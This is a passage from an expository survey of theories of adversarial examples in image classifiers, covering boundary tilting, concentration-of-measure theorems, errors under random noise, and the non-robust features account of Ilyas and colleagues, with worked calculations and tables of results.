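If tilting is the cause, adversarial perturbations should point away from the data manifold, along directions in which natural images do not vary. Testing this requires knowing where the manifold is. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) created a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. A program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. Every image the program can draw is on the manifold.

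Researchers attacked classifiers with PGD and, for each adversarial example, searched for the nearest image that a program could draw of the same letter in the same typeface. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbations left the manifold of such images almost at right angles. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

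The result fits boundary tilting, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem, because random noise would also leave the manifold nearly at right angles. The letter images have 784 pixels, and once the letter and typeface are fixed, the program has only six settings. A random direction in 784 dimensions has only about 9% of its length along any six of them. The measurement does rule out the idea that a typical adversarial perturbation is just a slight rotation or shift.

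Stutz and his co-authors then searched for errors on the manifold itself. They changed the program's settings z by a small amount ζ, where dec(z) is the image that the program draws:

maximise over ζ, with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η: L(θ, dec(z + ζ), y)

For handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, they first trained a separate generative network for each class to replace the program. They kept the classes separate so that a changed image would still belong to its class. They found on-manifold adversarial examples in every dataset, though with considerably more difficulty. A person can describe many of the changes, such as an 8 that loses its tail or a pullover that loses its collar.

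They also trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, both test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors, which the attack finds faster than random sampling would. But the success rate of regular attacks hardly changed. Their large budget of 0.3 might have hidden small improvements, but on CelebA, a set of face photographs, the average size of the perturbations led to the same conclusion.

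This is a problem for the overfitting version of boundary tilting. If the boundary tilted because the network fit accidents of a small training set, more images should reduce the tilt. The results make more sense if the tilt comes from a lack of constraint. New images from the same source constrain the function along the manifold, where it is already fairly accurate, but barely constrain it in directions in which none of the images vary.

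### What survives of the linear account

The arithmetic behind the linearity explanation holds whether or not the decision boundary is tilted. Wherever the gradient is a reasonable guide to a network's behaviour, a change aligned with it has a far greater effect than noise of the same size, and this advantage grows with the number of inputs. This explains why a search finds errors that random testing misses.

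Later work also supports the claim that errors fill broad regions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the distance to the boundary in up to 50 perpendicular directions around CIFAR-10 images. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from the closest direction to the fiftieth, which would be unlikely if the errors lay in small, scattered pockets.

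The claim that networks fail because they are too linear has fared worse. Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images are a direct counterexample to its general form. For deep networks, Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther away and makes it flatter. If too much linearity were the cause, we would expect the more robust network to have a more curved boundary, although a flat boundary is not quite the same as a linear score.

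The 2014 experiments suggest that the training objective matters more than the linear units. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with a hidden layer and enough units can approximate a function that stays constant around every training image, which a linear classifier can't do. When they trained a maxout network on a mixture of ordinary digits and digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, even though it still used maxout units. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, as expected from the √n arithmetic.

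The 17.9% figure comes from a single-step attack and may be far too low. Even so, adding altered images to the training loss gave very different results in networks of the same type. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures a geometric explanation for such changes, in which adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions in which the data vary little.

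## Two concentric spheres and the proofs that errors must lie close

The explanations from linearity and from tilted boundaries both trace adversarial examples to the kind of function that training produces. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed that the geometry of the input space might be enough to explain them. In a space with very many dimensions, a classifier that makes any errors may have an error close to almost every input, whatever function it has learned. Nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs, so the team tested the idea on an artificial problem.

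### Errors on the spheres themselves

Each input is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin and half on a sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. It could do this perfectly just by adding up the squares of the 500 numbers and checking whether the total is nearer to 1 or to 1.69.

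The team trained a network with two hidden layers of rectified linear units on 50 million random points, none of them repeated. The network made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

To search for errors, they ran PGD with a different projection, rescaling the point to its original length after each step. This kept the point on its own sphere, so it stayed on the data manifold and kept its true label.

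The search found errors near typical points. On the inner sphere, a random point was on average 0.18 from the nearest error. Two random points on that sphere are about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart. When the team repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

Two-dimensional slices through the space show how the test missed such errors. In a random slice, the decision boundary ran almost midway between the two circles, but in a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Such slices are so rare that none of 20 million random points landed on one.

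These errors lie on the data manifold, so adversarial examples don't have to be off it. Images may still differ from the spheres, since Stutz and colleagues had more trouble finding errors on the manifold than off it.

### An ellipsoid that is wrong along most of its axes

It is hard to see what a network with two hidden layers has learned, so the team also trained a simpler one, whose hidden units square their inputs. If we rotate the coordinates suitably, its decision boundary is the set of points where

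α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

Here the zᵢ are the rotated coordinates and the αᵢ depend on the fitted parameters. The boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed along 500 perpendicular axes, and it reaches 1/√αᵢ from the centre along axis i. To separate the classes perfectly, it must fit between the two spheres, so every αᵢ must lie between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. If even one αᵢ is outside this range, there are errors on one of the spheres.

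With unlimited fresh data, training reached a perfect solution. When the training set was limited to one million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its axes were wrong. The number of wrong axes is given as 325 of 500 in the paper's text, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, and as 394 in a figure caption, with an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.

A small calculation makes this less mysterious. Suppose 250 of the αᵢ are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5, so that all 500 are wrong. The squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1. If the first group contributes a share p of that total, the left side of the equation is

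1.1p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.6p

The network misclassifies the point only if this exceeds 1, which requires p to be above 0.83. For a random point, p is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, because it combines hundreds of small contributions, so an error is more than ten standard deviations away. On the outer sphere, an error requires p to be below 0.15, which is just as unlikely. The mistakes in the two groups cancel on almost every random point, but an attacker can undo the cancellation by making the first group's coordinates larger and the second group's smaller. Moving a point on the inner sphere with p = 0.5 a distance of only 0.36 is enough to produce an error.

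Gilmer and colleagues write that the network "sums 'incorrect' numbers together and obtains the correct answer". They also calculated that a classifier for 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of its inputs and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

In another experiment, the team started the quadratic network from parameters that produced no errors, then continued with standard training on the limited data. The average loss on test points fell, but the loss at the worst points rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. At the start, the network already gave the correct class a probability above 0.998, but cross-entropy loss keeps falling as that probability approaches one. Training could therefore lower the loss by moving from a correct function to an incorrect one.

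### Concentration of measure

The team explains the small distances by concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that takes up a fair share of the space.

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. That is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.045 in 500. Whichever direction we call north, a point's height above the equator is its coordinate in that direction, so in 500 dimensions almost every point is very near the equator. A band that extends 0.1 to either side of the equator covers 10% of the surface in three dimensions and about 97% in 500.

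Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the sphere, and the errors form a cap around the north pole. In three dimensions, the cap extends only 11 degrees from the pole, and most points are far from it. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies near the equator, so the cap must extend to within 6 degrees of the equator to cover 1%. Almost every correctly classified point is therefore close to an error.

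No other arrangement of the errors would keep them farther away on average. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the fact that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest boundary. On a sphere, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it, among all sets of the same size. Gilmer's team used this to prove a bound for every classifier with an accuracy of at least one half on the inner sphere:

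d(E) ≤ O( Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n )

Here E is the set of errors on the inner sphere, μ is the error rate there, and d(E) is the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations above the mean.

For an error rate of one in a million, Φ⁻¹ is about 4.75. Dividing this by √500 (22.4) gives a distance of 0.21, compared with 1.41 between random points.

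The big-O bound in the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, and this calculation assumes it is 1. The proof sketch in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of √2, which would give 0.30, and a sign error in the argument of Φ⁻¹. Geometry supports the smaller figure, since the cap begins at a height of 0.213 and a point on the equator reaches it by moving 0.214. The paper's plotted curve also uses a constant of 1 and matches the team's simulation with a million random points.

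The bound grows very slowly as accuracy improves. To double the permitted distance from 0.21 to 0.42, the error rate would have to fall from one in a million to about 10⁻²¹.

The team compared the bound with 60 networks of three designs, from the quadratic network to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest that the theorem allows. They left out the most accurate networks, which made too few errors for the rate to be measured. We can still make a rough check for one of these, the first network described above. It made no errors on 10 million points, which suggests an error rate below about three in ten million. At such a rate, the largest average distance the theorem allows is at least 0.22. The measured distance was 0.18, so that network's errors were somewhat closer than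 the theorem requires.

On the spheres, explaining why almost every point has an error nearby reduces to explaining why the network makes any errors at all. The quadratic network trained on unlimited data made none, so the theorem does not limit it.

### Theorems for other kinds of data

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to every space in which measure is concentrated. If a classifier errs on, say, 1% of inputs from such a space, then almost every input is close to an error.

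The proof takes two steps. First, suppose that more than half of all inputs were far from every error. By concentration, nearly every point, including some of the errors, would be close to one of these inputs, which is a contradiction. So at least half of all inputs are close to an error. Second, by concentration again, nearly all inputs are close to that half, and therefore close to an error.

Their examples include any input made up of n independent parts, where changing on the order of √n parts is enough to produce an error. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find such errors for these inputs in a reasonable (polynomial) time, which the existence of the errors alone does not guarantee. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar's team left open whether natural images are concentrated.

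Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for the classifier to make errors on ordinary inputs. They considered images in the cube of pixel values from 0 to 1 and made two assumptions. The classifier must assign no more than half of the cube to the class in question, which is true for all classes except perhaps one. And the class must not be too dense anywhere. Let U be its greatest density, as a multiple of the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the cube. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another class's region, with a probability of at least

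1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the proof gives only π.

If a class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and more than 99% of its images are within a distance of 1 of another class. That distance is small for images the size of CIFAR-10's, where random points are 22.6 apart, so no classifier could be robust on such data.

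The guarantee disappears quickly as U grows. At an L2 norm of 1.74, the most that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows, the formula gives a probability below zero once U exceeds about 146,000. Even a class spread evenly over 99.6% of the range of every pixel value has a larger U than that. We could apply the theorem again inside that slightly smaller cube, but this wouldn't help with photographs, because they don't fill a cube of any size.

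The theorem is also of little use for the usual L∞ budget. Suppose images are spread evenly over the cube and a classifier checks only whether the first pixel value is above one half. A change of up to 8/255 can alter its answer only when that value is within 8/255 of one half, which is true of about 6% of images.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption that seems closer to real images. They supposed that a generator turns a list of d random numbers, drawn from a bell curve, into an image. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change to the list makes only a small change to the image. If it never stretches distances by more than a factor L, and no class has more than half of the images, then the share of images with an error within a distance η is at least

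1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

With η = 2L, the share is more than 80% for every possible classifier. If the images are scaled to a typical length of √d, a perturbation of length 2L is small compared with the images whenever L is far below √d.

This theorem covers errors on the manifold, where the perturbation leads to another image the generator can produce. Fawzi's team proved that allowing other perturbations need not make a classifier much easier to fool. Any classifier can be modified to replace each input with the nearest image from the generator before classifying it. Fooling the modified classifier then takes a perturbation at least half as long as fooling the original takes on the manifold.

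They also offered an explanation for transfer. If two classifiers disagree on only a small share of generated images, then for most images some short perturbation changes the output of both. The theorem shows only that such a perturbation exists, which is weaker than the experimental finding that a perturbation computed for one network also caused errors in another.

The theorem leaves much of the vulnerability unexplained. For a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with d = 100, it guarantees that a quarter of images have an error within 10% of the image's own length. A standard network needed perturbations of 0.02% of that length, 500 times smaller than the bound, and an adversarially trained one needed 0.2%, 50 times smaller. The team acknowledged that the bound may be loose, but a limit that applies equally to both networks cannot explain the tenfold difference between them.

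### Errors under random noise

These theorems depend on a distribution of images that nobody knows. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided the problem by studying noise they added themselves. They took one image, added an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each pixel, and counted how often the classifier got the noisy image wrong.

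If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate μ under this noise fixes the distance d from the original image to the boundary:

d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, so an error lies more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image. The √n arithmetic of the linearity argument applies here in reverse, so a rare failure under large random noise implies a nearby failure in one particular direction.

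The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, so the team tested it on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they measured the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most results were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with a boundary farther away than predicted.

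In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, while the noise had a typical length of 31.4. An attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, so the noise errors for one class don't show how close the nearest error overall is.

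The team also proved a bound that holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. Among all the noisy versions of an image, the median distance to the nearest error is at most σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), with equality when the errors lie behind a flat boundary. Five networks came close to this limit. The proof assumes only that the noise follows a bell curve, which the experimenter guarantees, so it applies to real networks and photographs. But it bounds only the distance from noisy images, and the link to clean images rests on the measurements.

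This is good evidence that adversarial examples are not an unusual kind of error. In the two-dimensional slices that Ford's team drew, the error found with noise and the error found with PGD were in the same connected region. This also counts against the 2013 suggestion that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. We still need to explain why networks fail under noise.

### Whether natural images meet the assumptions

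Gilmer's team had already found that the sphere theorem does not carry over to MNIST, where a low error rate does not force errors to be close. A sphere extends equally in every direction, whereas handwritten digits vary mostly along about 100 directions out of 784. The team constructed an imaginary set of errors by marking as wrong the 1% of digits farthest out along the direction of greatest variation. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59 in L2 norm. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but its errors were about 5.0 away, so training can move errors farther away without reducing their number.

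*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a more general objection. Concentration puts most points of a region near its edge, but natural images may be a tiny fraction of the inputs that a network assigns to their class. If natural images all lay near the centre of the region, the theorem could hold for most points in the region without applying to those images.

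Shafahi's team separated the effect of dimension from that of the data's spread by replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the smallest perturbation that can fool every classifier then grows in exact proportion to the length of the image, so the added dimensions make no fundamental difference. Tanay and Griffin had shown the same for linear classifiers, also using enlarged digits. Standard networks, however, became easier to fool on the larger digits, which Shafahi's team attributed to training. They also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. The two have almost the same number of dimensions, 3,136 and 3,072, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, which the team attributed to the greater complexity of the images.

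In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. They called such a class "concentrated", which can be confusing because concentration of measure in the space has the opposite implication for robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel's team calls it "localized" instead in their 2026 study.

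That study, from June 2026, tested whether real images are localized. It used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and food (Food-30), and pictures from ten image generators that the classifier had to tell apart (ResynthDB). The team shrank the same pictures to several sizes to vary the number of dimensions without changing the subject matter. For each class, they enclosed the images in a box aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and computed the box's volume.

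The volumes were tiny. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's sides was about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and about 0.05 at 96 by 96. The volume is the product of the sides, so at the larger size it is roughly 0.05 to the power of 27,648. With a class this dense, Shafahi's formula gives a probability far below zero for realistic perturbations, so it guarantees nothing. Even at the smaller size, the guarantee would start only for changes of about half the range from black to white in a typical pixel.

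One weakness of the estimate is that it relies on only 300 photographs per seed class. To have enough data to compute a volume, the team made 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping and so on. A more varied collection would need a larger box, but the box would have to be larger by an astronomical factor before the theorem applied, so the conclusion that the theorem's density assumption fails seems safe.

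Localization does not guarantee robustness either, because the small regions that hold different classes might be close together. Pal and colleagues proved that robust classification is possible if the regions are also well separated, a condition that the 2026 team considered too hard to check for real images.

### Higher resolution and targeted attacks

Because the theorems no longer applied, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks directly. The networks covered four architectures, four image sizes and three datasets, and each combination was tested with standard training, adversarial training and two ways of cleaning up the input. The table shows the mean squared change per pixel value needed to make the most robust network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The last two columns convert this to an L2 norm.

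| Dataset | Squared change, 64 × 64 | Squared change, 400 × 400 | L2 norm, 64 × 64 | L2 norm, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The total length of the perturbation grew with resolution, but by much less than the length of a typical image, which grows by a factor of 6.25. The squared change per pixel therefore fell by a factor of between about 6 and 23. The team calls this a curse of dimensionality but leaves open whether it comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

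A simple construction suggests that the geometry of larger images doesn't necessarily make classifiers easier to fool. A robust network trained on small images can classify large ones if they are first shrunk by averaging neighbouring pixels. Averaging can't increase the mean squared size of a perturbation, so the combined classifier is at least as hard to fool, per pixel, as the original network. It would lose some accuracy because it ignores fine detail. The networks trained at high resolution were generally more accurate on unaltered images, and perhaps relying on that detail made them easier to fool.

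The study also extended the concentration argument to targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. The target's region may be much smaller than half of the cube, so the usual argument doesn't apply to it directly. But if the region has a volume of at least V₀, the points within √(ln(1/V₀)/π) of it make up at least half of the cube, and the usual argument applies to that larger set. This extra distance is 0.86 for ten regions of equal volume and 1.48 for a thousand, regardless of the number of dimensions n. Typical distances in the cube grow with √n, so the extra distance becomes negligible by comparison as n increases.

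A targeted attack on the seed images needed 3.8 times the squared change of an untargeted one at the smallest size and 2.3 times at the largest. For food, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. For the generated pictures, it fell at first but ended higher, at 3.9 compared with 3.5. Two of the three trends agree with the theorem, but they provide little evidence about the mechanism, because the theorem also assumes a bounded density, which the team had found to be unrealistic. It also assumes that no class's region is vanishingly small. The team considers this reasonable because the average volume is one divided by the number of classes, but a few regions could still be tiny.

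The inevitability theorems can also be tested against human vision, because the results of Shafahi's and Fawzi's teams hold for any rule that assigns labels to images, including a person's judgement. A photograph of 400 by 400 pixels has 480,000 dimensions whether a person or a network classifies it. If natural images met the theorems' assumptions and the distances in the theorems were small enough, imperceptible changes would alter what people see in most photographs. Fawzi and colleagues similarly concluded that either such changes can fool people too, which experiments would have to test, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions. To the extent that people still see a pig when a network's answer changes to an airliner, the number of dimensions can't fully explain the network's error.

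## A classifier trained only on mislabelled adversarial images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that a network may fail on a slightly altered photograph because it has learned faint patterns in images that people don't notice but that predict the label. In their account, an attack works by reversing these patterns. If that is right, a perturbation that makes a network label a dog as a cat contains real information about cats, and a second network should be able to learn from it.

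### Learning about cats from altered dogs

To test this, the team built a training set in which the perturbations were almost the only thing that could teach a network the correct classes. They used the following procedure on CIFAR-10.

1. Train a network (a ResNet-50, a common image architecture) on the original images in the standard way.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say cat.
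3. Run 100 steps of PGD to lower the network's loss for the label "cat", keeping the L2 norm of the perturbation within 0.5. The picture still shows a dog, but the network now labels it a cat.
4. Put the altered picture into a new training set with the label "cat".
5. Do the same for the other training images.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the new set, then test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

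A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about two levels out of 255. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

The team chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the visible content of a picture doesn't predict its label. With fixed targets, each class gets the label of the next one in the list, so every bird is labelled "cat" and every deer "dog". A network that learned these pairings from the visible content would fit the training labels perfectly but get almost every test image wrong, because it would answer "cat" for birds.

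The second dataset was Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. The adversarial changes to its images had an L2 budget of 3.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

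Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected, the network trained on random targets scored 55% and the one trained on fixed targets scored 44%.

The result for fixed targets is more surprising, because the network could have fitted its training set more easily by recognising each class and answering with the shifted label, such as "cat" for a bird. On the CIFAR-10 test images, its answers matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time and the true labels 43.7% of the time.

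As a control, the team made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which seldom changes its answer under perturbations of the allowed size. A new network trained on those images scored 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. With fixed targets, its answers matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content rather than the perturbations.

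These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks only exploit patterns that fit the training images by chance. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Suppose the first network gave a large weight to such a pattern. An attack could exploit that weight, and the second network would learn the same pattern from the perturbations, but this would not help it classify new photographs.

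### Useful and robustly useful features

In the paper's formal definitions, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

where E is the average over natural images and their labels. It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst permitted perturbation:

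E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust useful features, because both lower the average loss.

The definition includes some odd cases. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs one by combining a robust feature that predicts the label with a useless feature that an attacker can easily change. Their sum counts as useful and non-robust, although only the robust part predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but point out that such sums can't explain their results. An attack would change only the useless part, so a network trained on fixed targets would link the robust part to the wrong class and fail the test.

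### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem simple enough to solve with mathematics. Each class is a cloud of points that follows a bell curve in every direction. The two clouds have the same shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ, and their centres are at μ and −μ. The classifier with the fewest errors is

answer = sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

If the coordinates vary independently, this rule weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate that differs only slightly between the classes can therefore get a large weight if it varies even less within each class.

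In one example, each input has two coordinates, u and v. In class +1, u has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while v has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In class −1, the means are −1 and −0.1, and the standard deviations are the same. The best rule weights each coordinate by its class +1 mean divided by its variance, which gives 1/1² = 1 for u and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for v, so it predicts the class from the sign of u + 40v. This rule is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the sign of u alone.

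A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.2 is a tenth of the distance between the two centres, but four standard deviations of v. An attacker who lowers v by 0.2 moves its mean in class +1 from 0.1 to −0.1, which is its mean in the other class. Under attack, the usefulness of v falls from 0.89 to −0.89, while that of u falls from 0.71 to 0.57.

| Rule | Accuracy on unaltered points (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
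|---|---|---|
| Sign of u + 40v | 98.7 | 9.0 |
| Sign of u + v | 86.4 | 79.3 |
| Sign of u | 84.1 | 78.8 |

Adversarial training would produce roughly the middle rule. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for small budgets, adversarial training finds the same centres but overestimates the variances, with the largest relative increase in the directions of least variance. If we set the constant λ in their formula to 10, the variance assigned to v rises from 0.0025 to about 0.12 and the variance assigned to u rises from 1 to about 1.2, so the two weights become nearly equal.

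No classifier makes fewer errors on these two classes than the rule u + 40v, so more data or a better optimiser would only bring a network closer to it. The rule is vulnerable because the objective counts average errors on unaltered points and v predicts the class so well in this data. Tilting the boundary raises accuracy by almost 15 percentage points here, whereas it gained nothing in the earlier example, where v was close to zero in both classes.

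In this model, vulnerability also depends on how distance is measured. The L2 norm limits how far the attacker can change an input, while the best classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon because people choose the measure of similarity that determines which changes count as small.

### A training set with the non-robust features removed

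If the data are partly to blame, changing only the data should make a network more robust. The team tested this with a second experiment, which started from an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they picked another image at random and altered it until the network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to x:

minimise over z: ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂

Here g is the output of that layer. They gave the result z the label of x. Features that the robust network uses should now predict the label. Any other features should still come from the randomly chosen image, so they should not predict the label. As a control, they made another set in the same way from a standard network. They then trained a classifier on each set in the standard way and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

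| Training | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy at L2 0.25 (%) | Accuracy at L2 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Standard, set from the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Standard, set from the standard network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Standard training on the "robust" set produced a network far more robust than one trained the same way on the original images. Engstrom and colleagues take this as a counterexample to any claim that some part of standard training, such as gradient descent or a particular architecture, causes adversarial examples regardless of the dataset.

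However, the robustness gained this way is limited. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack and measured 18.93% accuracy at an L2 norm of 0.5, a little below the original figure. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found 2.0% accuracy at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. That limit allows an L2 norm more than three times as large as the one in the 2019 tests. The two papers draw different conclusions, which could both be right. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the "robust" set still contains non-robust features, and Li and colleagues conclude that the data can't be the only source of the problem.

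### Why perturbations transfer

Szegedy's team found in 2013 that adversarial examples transfer between networks, and shared features give a simple explanation. Two networks trained on different photographs of cats and dogs tend to learn the same predictive patterns, because these patterns are common to cats and dogs in general. A perturbation that reverses such a pattern for one network also reverses it for the other.

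Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each one on the fixed-target images made with the ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images, which indicates how readily that architecture learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. They also trained each one normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. The architectures that were more accurate in the first test were fooled more often in the second. The explanation predicts this trend, though five architectures is a small sample.

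### Robust features that leak into the perturbations

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), published in the online journal Distill, collects six comments on the paper. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the second network had really learned from non-robust features.

The team's reply gives an example of how the classifier might have learned from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by at most 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature has no correlation with the new labels. The attack then raises it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog". This creates a weak correlation in the right direction that a network could learn from.

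To measure the effect, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. When trained on the random-target images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 equivalent is 63.3%. He calls his estimate a weak lower bound because a deeper network might extract more.

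With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. This is expected because an attack can weaken the robust feature from 1 to 0.9 but can't reverse it, so it still points to the wrong class. The fixed-target result of 43.7% is therefore much better evidence for non-robust features than the higher figure for random targets.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images, including tissue samples and chest X-rays. On the tissue samples, the new network scored 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing, though some of that may be due to leakage. Their comparison of training methods avoids this problem and also suggests that non-robust features help with unaltered images. Standard training scored 88.55% on the tissue samples, and adversarial training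 scored 76.08%. When the team blurred or otherwise degraded the test images, adversarial training did better, scoring 45.78% compared with 24.89% for standard training.

A feature that predicts the label on average can mislead a network on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features.

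*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that perturbations contain features of the target class that people can identify, and that this is why networks learn from seemingly wrong labels. That would contradict the claim that the patterns are meaningless to people, but the patterns would still be predictive, and a small change could still add or remove them.

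### Learning from wrong labels without any perturbation

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it classified 63.1% of test images correctly. He then took the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labelled them with its wrong answers, and trained a new network on those images alone. The new network classified 49.7% of test images correctly.

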